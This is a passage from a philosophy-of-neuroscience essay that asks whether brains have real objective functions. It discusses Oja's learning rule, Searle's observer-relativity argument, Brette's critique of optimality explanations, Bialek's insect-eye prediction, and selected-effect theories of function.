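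Richards and colleagues' framework doesn't require learning rules to follow a gradient, and it allows a brain to have several objectives at once. They also accept that some features of brains come from constraints unrelated to optimization. These concessions are sensible, but they make particular claims harder to test.

Suppose the food network must also save energy, so we subtract ½(w₁² + w₂²) from its score. The best weights are now (1.5, 0.8) instead of (3, 1), and the network predicts 1.5 units of food when there are 3. An observer who considered only accuracy would think it had learned badly. But if we choose a separate energy penalty for each weight after seeing the final weights, we can make any w₁ between 0 and 3 optimal, along with any w₂ between 0 and 1. The theory is informative only if we set the penalties using something other than the final weights, such as measurements of the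 energy needed to maintain synapses.

### The size of the genome

Richards and colleagues argue that the genome is too small to specify a large brain's computations, so learning must supply much of the detail. This is a reason to expect such a brain to have objectives.

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs and can store at most 2 bits in each, or about 6 billion bits in total. The brain has perhaps 100 trillion synapses. Even if the genome did nothing but list synaptic strengths, it would have less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for each one.

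This shows that a genome can't list every connection, but it could still contain rules for generating them. A short rule such as "connect each neuron to its nearest neighbors" would determine billions of connections without any learning. Even if experience does supply the detail, it could do so through a rule that doesn't improve anything, such as the circling rule of Ninou and colleagues, which would fit easily into any genome.

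The argument therefore also needs the premise that what brains learn from experience is mostly useful, even in surroundings their ancestors never encountered. A short rule that reliably gives useful results in new conditions must somehow respond to what is useful in them. The argument is plausible for mammals, though it doesn't show which objective the rule improves. It has little force for the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose genome of about 100 million base pairs could, in principle, list all of its 302 neurons and several thousand synapses.

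### Whether learning has to improve something

Another argument starts from what learning means. A stroke changes the brain, but nobody calls the damage learning. According to Richards and colleagues, a change counts as learning only if something gets better, and a measure of what gets better is an objective function.

Suppose we accept this definition. When the food network's weights change from (0, 0) to (3, 1), its predictions improve if the food stays where it was and get worse if the food has disappeared. So whether the change is an improvement depends on the standard we apply, and the definition doesn't tell us where that standard comes from. A pupil's French can improve by the standard of an examiner's marking scheme without the marking scheme being in the pupil's brain.

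The definition is also open to doubt. People learn to fear harmless dogs, and it isn't obvious what gets better when they do. Some other quantity could improve, such as the speed of escape from anything resembling a dog that once bit them. But if any quantity will do, the definition excludes almost nothing, since even the stroke improves something. The argument shows at most that the word "learning" presupposes a standard, not that the standard belongs to the brain.

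A better argument starts from the observation that rats get faster at finding food in a maze by changing enormous numbers of synapses. Richards and Kording (2023), in *The study of plasticity has always been about gradients*, argue that small changes improve performance when they correlate with the gradient of an objective function that measures it. With 10,000 synapses, a small random change typically has a cosine of only about ±0.01 with the gradient, and is as likely to worsen performance as to improve it. Steady improvement therefore requires some mechanism that favors changes positively correlated with the gradient.

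Richards and Kording reinterpret familiar findings along these lines. In Hebbian plasticity, synapses change according to the joint activity of the neurons on either side, so a synapse doesn't change if its input neuron was silent. This avoids a useless change, just as the gradient for the smell weight is zero when there is no smell. Dopamine-dependent changes similarly track reward and stop when everything is predictable. Richards and Kording conclude that physiologists have always implicitly been looking for ways the brain approximates gradients.

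That conclusion goes a little too far. A change at 80 degrees to the gradient correlates with it and improves performance, but approximates it poorly. The experimenter also chose the performance measure that defines the gradient. The rat's faster runs are good evidence that its synapses changed in a direction that favors fast runs, but that direction also favors many other things.

### What kind of explanation an objective gives

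Richards and colleagues compare explaining a brain by its objective, learning rule and architecture to explaining species by natural selection, which compactly explains why species have the traits they do, although nobody could use it to predict each species. They make this comparison in reply to the possible objection that such an explanation doesn't tell us what any particular neuron does.

The comparison with natural selection is a good argument for compact explanations, but a weaker one for objectives. We can describe natural selection as a process in which variants that leave more offspring become more common. This description doesn't mention any quantity being maximized, and its closest counterpart in the brain is the learning rule.

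Biologists use objectives to explain particular traits. *Moving Beyond Causes* (Rice 2013) examines how this works, using G. A. Parker's model of dung flies as one example. In each mating cycle, a male spends an average of 156 minutes searching for a female and guarding her afterwards, plus the time he spends copulating. Longer copulation fertilizes more eggs, but each extra minute adds fewer than the last. To fertilize the most eggs per minute over many cycles, he should stop when the gain from another minute falls to the average gain per minute over the whole cycle. Parker's model predicts 41 minutes of copulation, and real flies average 36.

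Rice points out that showing a strategy is the best available doesn't explain why the flies follow it. The model also needs assumptions about why the population should arrive at that strategy, including that fertilizing eggs faster increases fitness, that offspring inherit the behavior, and that the population is large enough for chance not to matter. Together, these assumptions make the best strategy an equilibrium, a state that the population tends to reach and keep.

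Objectives in the brain need similar support, and a learning rule can provide it. For Oja's neuron, the variance of the output divided by the squared length of the weights is highest along one axis. That alone doesn't explain why the weights end up there, but the proof that the rule never lowers this quantity on average does. We can also use the proof to work out what would have happened under other conditions. If the second input had varied more than the first, the weights would have settled on the other axis. The explanation works even though nothing in the neuron holds the value of this quantity.

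In a sense, the rule alone explains all this, since we could calculate every step from the rule, the inputs and the starting weights. But the objective lets us predict where the weights will end up without calculating the steps. It also explains why a neuron with a different rule, one that divides its weights by their length after each step, ends up with weights pointing in the same direction.

Rice goes further and argues that many optimality explanations aren't causal, because they leave out or distort the real causes. Rice (2012), in *Optimality Explanations*, had already rejected the view that they are causal explanations with some causes omitted. Other philosophers do regard them as causal. The dispute matters less for brains than one might expect, because on either view the explanation fails if the system doesn't tend towards the optimum, and the variance doesn't have to act on the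 synapses.

### When a task constrains the brain

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that a function can explain a form when few other forms could perform that function. They discuss a network that Olshausen and Field optimized in 1996 to transmit images accurately with as little total activity as possible. Its units came to respond to edges at particular orientations, much like neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, although nobody had built edge detectors into it. This suggests that V1 neurons respond to edges because doing so conveys natural images with little activity.

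This kind of explanation doesn't depend on which process did the optimizing. When Cao and Yamins apply the framework to organisms, they replace the objective function with a goal related to fitness, and the learning rule with evolution and lifetime learning together. Their explanation of V1 could therefore be correct even if no synapse there followed a rule that improved accuracy or economy, as long as evolution favored both. This makes their position easier to defend, but a success for their method isn't automatically evidence that the brain's learning rules improve the same objective.

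Cao and Yamins claim only that optimization has made brains reasonably good at their tasks, not that brains are optimal. They call their approach "methodological adaptationism" because it assumes, for the sake of inquiry, that strong selection for some function produced the feature under study. If the feature was an accident of history, they think there is no "why" to discover.

Cao and Yamins expect the approach to work best for difficult tasks. Many different networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a gray background, but far fewer can sort photographs into 1,000 categories. From this they infer that two systems that succeed at the harder task are more likely to resemble each other, which they call the contravariance principle. They define one task as harder than another if every system that solves the first also solves the second, so by definition the harder task can't have more solutions.

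The remaining solutions may still differ. Suppose two weights in series must have a product of 1. Infinitely many pairs work, including (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (−1, −1). If we also require w₁² + w₂² to be as small as possible, only (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are left, and the middle neuron responds in opposite ways in the two cases. A modeler could decide to ignore differences of sign, but would then need a reason to ignore those differences and not others. Cao and Yamins themselves treat how tightly a task constrains a given brain system as an empirical question.

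Researchers can test whether a trait results from optimization for a particular task by training networks on different tasks. Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023), in *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*, recommend optimizing networks for a task and checking whether they develop the same characteristics as people who perform it. For instance, people find faces much harder to recognize upside down, and the effect is larger for faces than for most other objects. Networks trained to identify faces show this effect too, while networks trained to classify objects don't. This difference is evidence that the effect results from optimization for face recognition. But researchers can compare only the tasks they think to try, and a network can share a human peculiarity without having acquired it in the same way.

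How satisfying this explanation is depends partly on what one wants explained. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, attributes much of the controversy over network models to disagreement about what counts as scientific progress. A researcher who wants to know which cells produce the inversion effect won't learn that from the training task.

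### Recent versions of the proposal

*The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2023) recasts the approach using ideas from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. On this view, the core of a research program often cannot be falsified directly, and scientists should judge it by whether it keeps generating new insights. That standard suits the claim that the brain optimizes something, which is too weak to test alone. More specific hypotheses, such as that V1 keeps its activity low, can still be falsified.

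Later work has mostly kept the framework while changing its parts. *Beyond the reducing valve* (2026), a paper on altered states of consciousness, lists training data as a fourth component. This is useful because networks with the same objective, learning rule and architecture will learn different weights from different data. The free energy principle holds that brains minimize a single quantity related to how surprising their inputs are. The paper treats this as one class of objective among many, because using a single objective for everything makes it hard to distinguish the effects of different objectives and architectures.

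*Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation* (2025) extends optimization to the learning rules themselves. It treats a rule as a strategy for crossing a landscape of losses that the learner can only partly observe, and derives the best strategy under various conditions. Gradient descent is best for a learner that looks only a short way ahead. Planning further ahead leads to momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous one. Incomplete control over the parameters leads to rules that don't follow a gradient. A synapse that departs from the gradient might therefore be doing as well as its limited control allows, though the strength of this explanation depends on independent evidence for those limits.

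Gradient descent can also serve as a standard even if the brain doesn't use it. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* (2026) uses it to simulate how a visual area should change when monkeys learn to recognize objects, but leaves open how their synapses actually change. The paper justifies this by calling gradient descent the optimal way for a distributed system to adapt. That claim is too strong, because Surace and colleagues showed that the steepest direction depends on how we measure distance.

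A talk at CNS (2026), a computational neuroscience conference, proposed a different rule on biological grounds. Ordinary gradient descent can turn an excitatory synapse into an inhibitory one, which violates Dale's law that a neuron's outgoing synapses are all excitatory or all inhibitory. It also fails to produce the log-normal distribution of synaptic strengths found in real brains, where most synapses are weak and a few are very strong.

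The talk's alternative, exponentiated gradient, multiplies each weight by a factor instead of adding to it. In the food network at (1, 0.5), both slopes are 2. With a step size of 0.1, the ordinary rule adds 0.2 to both weights. Exponentiated gradient multiplies both by about 1.22, which adds 0.22 to the first and 0.11 to the second. Positive weights stay positive, and repeated multiplication tends to produce log-normal strengths. For small steps, exponentiated gradient is still steepest ascent, under a measure of distance that counts a given change as larger in a weak synapse than in a strong one. The distribution of synaptic strengths is therefore some evidence about which measure of distance suits the brain, although any other multiplicative process could produce the same distribution.

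## The case that a brain's objectives exist only relative to an observer

Oja's rule would raise the variance of a neuron's output, for a weight vector of a given length, even if nobody studied neurons. It is less obvious that high variance is the neuron's objective. Some critics hold that a quantity becomes an objective only when somebody values it. Others object that theorists don't say what a brain is best at, or which alternatives it beats. Still others think that what counts as the objective depends on the investigator's question. These criticisms are distinct, so a reply to one may not answer the others.

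### Searle on money and hearts

The philosopher John Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, calls a feature of the world observer-relative if it depends on the attitudes of conscious agents, and observer-independent if it doesn't. As a rough test, he asks whether the feature could have existed if there had never been any conscious agents. The gravitational attraction between the earth and the moon could have existed without them, but a twenty-dollar bill could not, because nothing in the physics or chemistry of the paper makes it money.

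Observer-relative features need not be arbitrary or matters of opinion. Someone who thinks a twenty-dollar bill is worth fifty dollars is wrong. Such features can also appear in causal explanations. *The Explanation of Cognition* (Searle, 1997) gives the example of a rise in American interest rates that makes the dollar rise against the pound. But interest rates affect the dollar through the attitudes of investors and bankers, who are themselves part of the economy.

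Searle holds that all functions are observer-relative, including biological ones. The heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, and according to Searle, we single out pumping as its function because we value life and survival. If we thought the most important thing in the universe was to glorify God by thumping, the heart's function would be to thump. He argues that a function is a cause that serves a purpose, and that causes alone don't supply purposes. This is compatible with his earlier remark in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) that hearts "intrinsically pump blood", since pumping would occur without observers, whereas calling it the function ranks it above the heart's other effects.

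Searle's example of the thumping heart is less persuasive than it looks. A poisoner will still agree that his victim's heart is failing, even though he wants the victim dead, so judgments about function don't simply follow the speaker's values. Searle could reply that the poisoner borrows a standard from people who do value life. He may be right, but then functions depend much less on the observer than the example suggests.

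### The argument applied to objectives

Searle's argument is about functions, and it needs some extra premises to reach objective functions. One version goes as follows.

1. A function is an effect that serves a purpose, so it brings a standard by which something can do well or badly. (Searle)
2. The causes at work in a nonconscious process don't include such a standard. It comes from agents who value some results above others. (Searle)
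3. An objective function also brings a standard, because it scores some synaptic weights as better than others. (Extension)
4. The synaptic changes behind learning are nonconscious, and the animal doesn't choose the score. (Extension)
5. So a brain's objective function exists, as an objective, only relative to the researchers who score the brain by it. (Extension, from 1 to 4)
6. A feature that exists only relative to outside observers isn't among the causes of what they observe. (Searle)
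7. So the objective doesn't cause the synapses to change as they do. (Extension, from 5 and 6)

The fourth premise has exceptions. A violinist who practices in order to play in tune has that goal whatever anyone else thinks, and Searle counts desires as observer-independent. *Subjective functions* suggests that the ability to make up new objectives is characteristic of human-like intelligence. The argument applies only to objectives that neuroscientists attribute to synapses and brain areas, not to those that people adopt for themselves.

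The third premise is the weakest, because "objective function" can mean either a mathematical function of the weights that learning happens to raise, or that function plus the claim that higher values are better. Only the second meaning includes a standard. One of Searle's own examples supports the distinction. He treats it as an observer-independent fact that a rock that drops from a cliff falls ½gt² meters in t seconds. If we time the fall at 3 seconds and work out that the cliff is about 44 meters high, we have used the rock as a simple computer. The fall counts as a computation only relative to us, but the rock falls the same distance whether or not we use it that way. Similarly, the proof about Oja's rule holds whatever anyone values.

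Mathematicians have a neutral term, "Lyapunov function", for a quantity that a system's dynamics can push in only one direction. The variance divided by squared length explains where the weights end up just as well if we call it a Lyapunov function instead of an objective. The conclusion in step 7 doesn't undermine this explanation either, because the explanation doesn't require the variance to act on the synapses.

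The argument does threaten the suggestion that a neuron would be *failing* if its variance fell. A defender can drop this suggestion, but then the neuron's variance is an objective only in the sense that a rolling stone's height is. Richards and colleagues want a stronger sense than that, because they define learning as a change for the better.

Searle explains the vestibulo-ocular reflex without giving it an objective. When the head turns 10 degrees to the right, the reflex turns the eyes about 10 degrees to the left, which keeps the image steady on the retina. Instead of saying that the reflex follows a rule or minimizes image motion, Searle says that the eyes move this way because of the structure of the visual system, and that animals with steadier images are more likely to survive. He models this explanation on Darwin's account of the shapes of fish. It still includes steadiness, but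 as an effect of the reflex rather than a goal.

For a brain that learns, this translation must include a third statement, about how synapses change within one lifetime. An objective is a compact way to make that statement, even for someone who fully accepts Searle's account of purposes.

### Whether anything in the brain computes

Searle also makes two arguments about computation. The first starts from the textbook definition, on which a computer manipulates symbols such as 0s and 1s, and almost anything can serve as the symbols, including voltages, cogs and water pipes. He infers that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same formal structure as the program. The second is that a physical state is a symbol only if someone treats it as one. Preston stresses that the two arguments are distinct and that Searle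 considers the second more fundamental.

Neither argument directly affects implicit objectives, because a brain could have them without computing anything. The arguments matter more for Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, who expect parts of the brain to compute cost functions.

The philosopher David Chalmers answered the argument about the wall in the 1990s. He argued that the wall runs WordStar only if its molecules would also have passed through the right states had a user pressed different keys. Matching their actual states to one run of the program after the fact isn't enough. Searle had already conceded that a tighter definition could probably exclude the wall, so this reply doesn't refute his deeper point.

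Chalmers's demand is useful for objectives too. For any path a brain's weights have taken, we can find some function that rose along it, because elapsed time always does. It is much harder to find a function of the weights that would also have risen from other starting points and with other inputs. The quantity that Oja's rule improves passes this test, because the proof covers every starting point except zero, and other inputs only change the matrix C.

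Gualtiero Piccinini, another philosopher, also tries to define computation without an interpreter. On his account, a computer is a mechanism whose function is to process some medium according to a rule, and its states need not mean anything to anyone. Whether computation is observer-independent then depends on whether functions are. Piccinini's *Teleological Functions* (2021) defends the view that a part's function is its contribution to a goal of the organism. *Rethinking Biological Functions* explains that organisms spend energy on goals such as survival and development, and that their parts contribute to these goals regularly and reliably. The heart's function is to circulate blood because this delivers oxygen and nutrients to the cells. Thumping makes no such contribution, so it is not a function of the heart, even if an observer values it.

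This is a good answer to the case of the thumping heart, but one can still ask why survival counts as a goal rather than just something living things tend to do. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* reports the complaint that the account "kicks the can down the road". Even if survival is a goal, sharper vision and lower energy use both contribute to it. Piccinini's account could therefore establish that a synapse has some function without identifying which quantity its learning rule is for.

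In *Brains as computers* (2022), the neuroscientist Romain Brette questions whether brains compute, but his argument doesn't depend on observers. Planets obey laws that we can calculate with, but they don't move by carrying out a finite series of steps. Likewise, a computable relation between two quantities in the brain doesn't show that the brain runs an algorithm to get from one to the other. To show that, researchers would have to identify elementary operations in the brain. Finding them would answer Brette, who treats the claim as unproven, but not Searle, who thinks it has no clear sense.

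### Best at what, and among which alternatives

Most of Brette's criticism of optimality is about missing details. In a series of blog posts, *What is computational neuroscience?*, he points out that a structure is optimal only by some criterion and among some set of alternatives. In the food network, for example, the best weights are (2, 1) instead of (3, 1) if no synapse can be stronger than 2.

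Brette compares weak optimality explanations to the claim that rich people are rich because they want to be, which fails because poor people want to be rich too. A tendency to improve guarantees at most that a system reaches a state it can't improve on by its usual steps, and which state that is depends on its history.

The criterion is often as uncertain as the alternatives. Researchers commonly give an animal a task and try to work out from its neural activity which algorithm it uses. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) observes that this assumes the neural dynamics are optimized for the task the researchers were able to impose, when even the animal's basic goal may be unknown. If the animal performs badly, a theorist can defend the claim of optimality by proposing what Levenstein and colleagues call a hidden cost.

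A more careful theorist could solve these serious problems, so they don't make objectives observer-relative in Searle's sense. Brette himself accepts several optimality explanations, including those for the branching of blood vessels and for some perceptual and motor tasks in which people perform nearly as well as possible. He writes that it "would be sad to discard them".

One of his examples is the physiologist Alan Hodgkin's 1975 analysis of the squid's giant axon, the long fiber that triggers its escape reflex. A faster signal helps the squid escape. Sodium channels carry the current that drives the signal along the axon, but each extra channel also increases the membrane's capacitance, its ability to store charge, which slows the signal. Hodgkin calculated the channel density at which the signal travels fastest. The density he calculated had the right order of magnitude. But speed changes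 little around this optimum, so the exact density could depend on something else.

The same calculation works less well for other axons, and Hodgkin suggested that speed may not be the main criterion there. Brette thinks energy may matter more in axons that fire often. The squid's giant axon fires at most a few times a minute, and its signals let in only about 1/300 as much sodium as leaks in anyway. Changing the criterion after a prediction fails looks suspiciously like adding a hidden cost, but here researchers can measure how often an axon fires, and find out whether it drives an escape, before they calculate any optimum.

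### Evolution without a fixed criterion

Brette's objections are stronger when someone claims that evolution has optimized a whole brain. Brette discusses the suggestion that the brain evolved for language. There was no language before there were speakers, so it can't have been a criterion from the start. Bees' color vision and the colors of the flowers they visit suit each other, so the criterion for each changed as the other species evolved. Survival and reproduction have always been criteria, but they apply equally to humans and nematode worms, so they can't explain why the two have such different nervous systems.

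He also argues that evolution may not raise any general score. Suppose bacterium B produces a poison and replaces organism A. A mutant of B, called C, reproduces faster and replaces B, but C's products are harmless to A. C is better than B, and B is better than A, but C and A can live side by side.

We could still score A, B and C as 1, 2 and 3, as long as a higher score doesn't always mean that one organism drives out the other. But Brette adds that A might have an advantage over C, for example by eating something that C needs. If A replaces C, no score will work, because C would have to rank above B, B above A, and A above C. For the same reason, no fixed function rises all the way around the loop in Ninou and colleagues' circling rule.

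So evolution as a whole may not be improving anything fixed, but a synaptic learning rule that it produced can still improve the same quantity throughout an animal's life. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording say that evolution matched the brain's cost functions to the animal's needs. This requires only that selection favored certain cost functions in the conditions of the time, which is compatible with Brette's argument because that argument rules out only a single criterion that guided all of evolution.

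### Who decides what counts as a parameter

In *The Brain, In Theory* (2026), Brette argues that evolution isn't engineering, because it has no goals, plans or advance knowledge. In an excerpt from the fourth chapter, Brette also objects to the line between dynamical variables and parameters. A dynamical variable, such as a neuron's activity, changes lawfully while a model runs. A parameter, such as a weight, stays fixed during the run, but the modeler can change it at will. Brette argues that the modeler draws this line and that it doesn't exist in the brain, where synaptic strengths also change lawfully all the time.

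His target is the idea that brains are programmable, but his point also applies to objective functions. F(W) scores each setting of the weights as though the weights stayed fixed while we evaluated them. In the earlier example of Oja's rule, with a learning rate of 0.1, a single input raised the variance from 1.36 to 1.60. The neuron never produces a series of outputs with either variance, because its weights have changed again by the next input. With a learning rate of 0.001, each step is about a hundredth as large, so the variance at the current weights describes the recent outputs well.

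Weights and activity can therefore be distinguished by how fast they change, which is a real difference but a matter of degree. Some synaptic changes fade within a second and others last for years. A theorist who counts the brief changes as activity will write down a different objective from one who counts them as learning, and neither is necessarily mistaken.

A related problem is that F(W) also scores settings the brain could never reach. Brette notes that a cat can't program itself to play chess, although a fictional observer who could rewire its brain at will might make it play. If a cat's brain is compared with every possible wiring, the best one for many tasks is one that no cat could develop. Defenders can avoid this by considering only wirings that the learning rule can reach, but they then need to know the rule before they can say whether the brain is optimal.

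### Functions that depend on the question

The philosopher Carl Craver also denies that functions exist independently of observers, but for a different reason from Searle's. According to *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism*, he holds that the world contains only causal relationships and no true functions, and that investigators attribute functions when they choose a phenomenon to explain. That choice affects which parts they notice. The ancient physician Galen thought the heart shunted clean blood past blood carrying waste, so he took its central wall to be a filter. William Harvey compared the heart to a pump and could then see what its muscles did.

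Claims about function can still be wrong on this view. Once we have chosen a phenomenon to explain, the causal facts determine which parts contribute to it and how. Galen was wrong that blood passes through the central wall of a healthy adult heart, regardless of what he wanted to explain. If a synaptic rule keeps excitation and inhibition in balance and also helps to predict sensory input, Craver can accept both as functions, each relative to a different question. *The relationship between biological function and teleology* similarly describes Craver's perspectives as complementary, since explaining how a trait arose, how it works and what it contributes to a larger system are different tasks.

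Craver's position survives most replies to Searle because he already accepts much of what they claim. But it may unintentionally undermine another of his beliefs, that mechanisms really are organized into levels, with parts inside larger parts. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that he can't hold both views. One of its examples is ephaptic coupling, in which the mechanism cuts across the levels that neuroscientists use to explain signaling at synapses. If functions depend on the question, then so does the list of parts and levels. This matters for a phrase like "the objective of V1", which assumes that V1 is the right unit to have an objective.

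In *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), the philosopher of neuroscience Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that brains are so complicated and changeable that scientists can understand them only by leaving out most of the detail. A model can succeed in this way without showing what the brain is really like. An objective function is one such simplification. Even *Optimization principles, revisited* (Bialek, 2026), a physicist's defense of optimization, suggests that a theory of optimal systems might still be a useful idealization if organisms don't maximize anything.

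However, a description made for a purpose can still be true. A subway map straightens the tracks and leaves out the streets to suit passengers, but it shows the stations in their actual order, which doesn't depend on the passengers. Similarly, a model that ignores most of a neuron's chemistry can be right about where the neuron's weights will settle. Chirimuuta's warning still applies to anyone who treats each term in the model's equations as something in the brain.

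### "As if" descriptions

A description of perception can be true and still leave the mechanism open. Suppose a block looks 10 centimeters high and feels 13 centimeters high, and touch is less reliable, with twice the variance of sight. The most accurate combined estimate gives sight twice the weight of touch, which makes 11 centimeters. A brain could get this answer by representing probabilities and calculating with them, or it could have learned through trial and error to weight the two senses two to one. According to *Recursive Gaussian Processes and the Bayesian Brain* (2026), Colombo and Seriès concluded in 2012 that such experiments support only an instrumentalist reading, on which the probabilistic model is a tool for predicting behavior. That seems right about the mechanism, but if people's estimates are about as accurate as their senses allow, that accuracy is a fact about people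 rather than about the model.

The free-energy principle makes the "as if" reading more tempting. Free energy is an upper limit on how surprising a system's inputs are, given a model of what causes them. The principle applies to many systems that need not calculate free energy, and some defenders say only that such systems behave as if they were minimizing it. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) asks whether the models belong to the experimenters or organisms literally use them to stay alive.

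If a theorist can choose the model after watching a system, the claim that the system minimizes free energy is open to the same objection as Shoji and colleagues' natural-gradient theorem, which fits almost anything that improves. Oja's neuron is a better case for the defenders because the rule came first and the objective was then mathematically derived from it. Versions of the free-energy principle that specify which neurons carry which error signals are also more than "as if" descriptions, and experiments can count against them.

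Dennett's essay *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a way to take "as if" descriptions seriously. He proposes that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a full list, even if that description makes some mistakes. Suppose we run Oja's neuron a thousand times from random weights, with inputs whose variances are 2 and 1. We could list a thousand pairs of final weights, or we could say that nearly all are close to (1, 0) or (−1, 0). The second description is much shorter and also predicts the next thousand runs.

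Searle agrees that researchers might discover a pattern in the brain with the same form as a running program. He objects that the pattern would explain nothing because it would have no causal powers of its own. This requirement is too strict, since the pattern in Oja's neuron helps explain where the weights settle even though it acts on no synapse.

Dennett accepts, however, that two people may find different patterns in the same data, one simpler and the other more accurate, with no further fact about which is correct. Objectives could then be real without being unique. This leaves the criticism that Bredenberg and Savin support with mathematics, that several objectives fit the same synapse and the theorist picks one.

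### Predictions from the size of an insect's head

If objectives were only in the eye of the beholder, it is hard to see why some of them should predict things that nobody has measured yet. Bialek's classic example is the insect eye, which consists of many small lenses. If each lens has width d and the head is a sphere of radius R, each lens covers an angle of about d/R. Smaller lenses therefore give a finer image. But light spreads out as it passes through a small opening, which blurs the image by an angle of about λ/d, where λ is the wavelength. Resolution is best when the two angles are about equal, and this gives

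d ≈ √(λR).

For light with a wavelength of half a micrometer and a head with a radius of 1 millimeter, the best lens width is about 22 micrometers. A head four times as large should have lenses twice as wide. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow tested this by going through the drawers of a natural history museum in Cambridge, and found that lens width grew with the square root of head size. The physicist Richard Feynman later found that the formula came within about 10 percent of the actual lens width for a bee.

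The formula has no parameters to fit to the insect data. It should fail in dim light, where wider lenses help by catching more light, and in acrobatic flight, where motion blurs the image anyway. It should therefore work best for large, slow insects that fly at midday, and Bialek reports that this is roughly correct.

Bialek sets conditions for every optimization principle. The theorist must define the quantity precisely, explain what stops it from being arbitrarily large, preferably measure how close the organism comes to the limit, and derive predictions for independent experiments. The problem must also be hard, because if random mechanisms score well too, the principle predicts very little. These conditions are close to Brette's demand for a criterion and a set of alternatives, and a theory that meets them answers most of his objections about particular traits. Few proposed objectives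 for learning in the brain come close to meeting them.

Searle could accept all of Barlow's measurements. He would say that insects with lenses of this width see more sharply, but that sharp sight is the lenses' purpose only relative to an observer. But Barlow's interest in resolution can't explain why lens width follows a square root across so many species. An observer who judged eyes by how brightly they glittered would have had no reason to expect that pattern. Something in the insects or their past must account for it, and the obvious candidate is that insects with sharper sight left more offspring. Bialek, however, doubts that we can yet say what evolutionary theory predicts, because cells that count single photons are among the most metabolically active in the body, and nobody knows how to weigh the energy they use against the benefit of seeing in the dark.

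## The case that a history of selection fixes the objective

Suppose insects have lenses of a certain width because sharper sight helped their ancestors leave more offspring. Some philosophers hold that such a history gives a part of an organism its function, whether or not anyone values the result. By the same reasoning, an objective could be a fact about a brain even if no neuron represents it, provided the brain has its present structure because that structure, or earlier versions of it, improved performance on the objective.

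### The heart's pumping and its sound

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that an effect of a thing is its function if the thing is there because it produces that effect. We have hearts because our ancestors' hearts pumped blood, and silent hearts would have kept them alive just as well. Pumping is therefore a function of the heart and thumping isn't. If someone valued thumping above everything else, as in Searle's example, that wouldn't change why hearts exist. The effect doesn't have to precede its own cause either, because the pumping that explains a newborn's heart took place in earlier hearts.

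But Wright's definition is too broad. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, recounts a well-known counterexample, a laboratory hose that leaks poisonous gas. The gas knocks out every scientist who comes to fix the leak, so the leak persists because of its effect, but knocking out scientists is not its function. In the 1980s Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan independently arrived at a narrower definition, on which selection must have favored the trait over alternatives because of the effect. The leak doesn't meet this condition because the hose wasn't selected over other hoses. Effects that do meet it are called selected-effect functions.

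A heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping, since its history doesn't change when it fails. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, argues that theories of function that ignore history handle such cases badly. On a historical theory, to suggest that a neuron is failing when its variance falls is to suggest that it isn't doing what kept earlier neurons of its kind in existence. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, adds that this sense of failure has nothing to do with values or ethics.

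The mathematics of Oja's neuron shows that its learning rule raises R, the variance of the output divided by the squared length of the weights. Suppose that animals whose neurons followed this rule kept more of the information in their inputs and left more offspring as a result. Raising R would then be the rule's selected effect, even though no neuron ever held the value of R. But the rule might instead have spread because it stops the weights from growing without limit, which saves energy. Its function would then be to limit the weights, and the rise in R would be a side effect, like the thump of a heart. Either history could have produced the same neuron following the same equation.

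So history adds something that the mathematics leaves out, but it may be very hard to discover. *Efficient Mechanisms* (Fuentes, 2023) reports Piccinini and Maley's objection that the relevant histories are often unknown and sometimes unknowable. Millikan answers that a complex trait is so unlikely to arise by chance that we can safely assume it has some history of selection. That seems right, but it shows only that the trait has some function, without identifying the function.

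### From evolution to learning

Evolution cannot have selected directly for most of what people learn. In people who read English, one area on the underside of the brain responds especially to letter strings that follow English spelling rules, but writing is too recent for evolution to have produced an area for it. Millikan explains such cases with derived functions. A chameleon in unfamiliar surroundings might take on a pattern that no chameleon has ever shown. Selection never favored that pattern, but it favored the mechanism that rearranges the skin's pigments, and this mechanism conceals the animal by producing patterns. The new pattern therefore derives its function, concealment, from the mechanism. Synaptic weights could likewise derive their functions from the learning mechanism that set them.

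Garson accepts derived functions but doubts that they are sufficient. The reading area might exist because of a mechanism for recognizing shapes, for communicating, or simply for tracking correlations, and each would give it a different function. Shea (2018), in *Functions for Representation*, finds that this problem varies from case to case. If infants have an evolved mechanism for recognizing people by their faces, what the mechanism learns about one person has the fairly specific function of tracking that person. Classical conditioning, by which a dog comes to associate a bell with food, has only the very general function of tracking something useful.

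Garson therefore extends direct functions to learning. On this generalized theory, a trait's function is the activity that contributed to its differential reproduction, *or its differential retention*, within a population. Synapses don't copy themselves, but some last while competing ones disappear. Garson argues that anyone who accepts selected-effect functions should accept this extension, because retention, like reproduction, distinguishes functions from accidents, explains why a structure is there and allows for malfunction.

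### One synapse in a kitten's brain

In a normal cat, about 80 percent of the neurons in the visual cortex respond to either eye. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel covered one eye of newborn kittens for a few months and found that most of these neurons then responded only to the open eye. Activity from the open eye must have helped to drive out the covered eye's synapses, because disuse alone does not cause this loss. Kittens raised in complete darkness kept nearly the normal proportion of neurons that respond to both eyes.

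Garson describes one hypothesis about how this happens, in which the receiving neuron produces a limited amount of a substance that synapses need to survive. When experimenters supplied extra, the two eyes' connections didn't separate into the usual alternating bands, and when they withheld it, connections from both eyes decayed.

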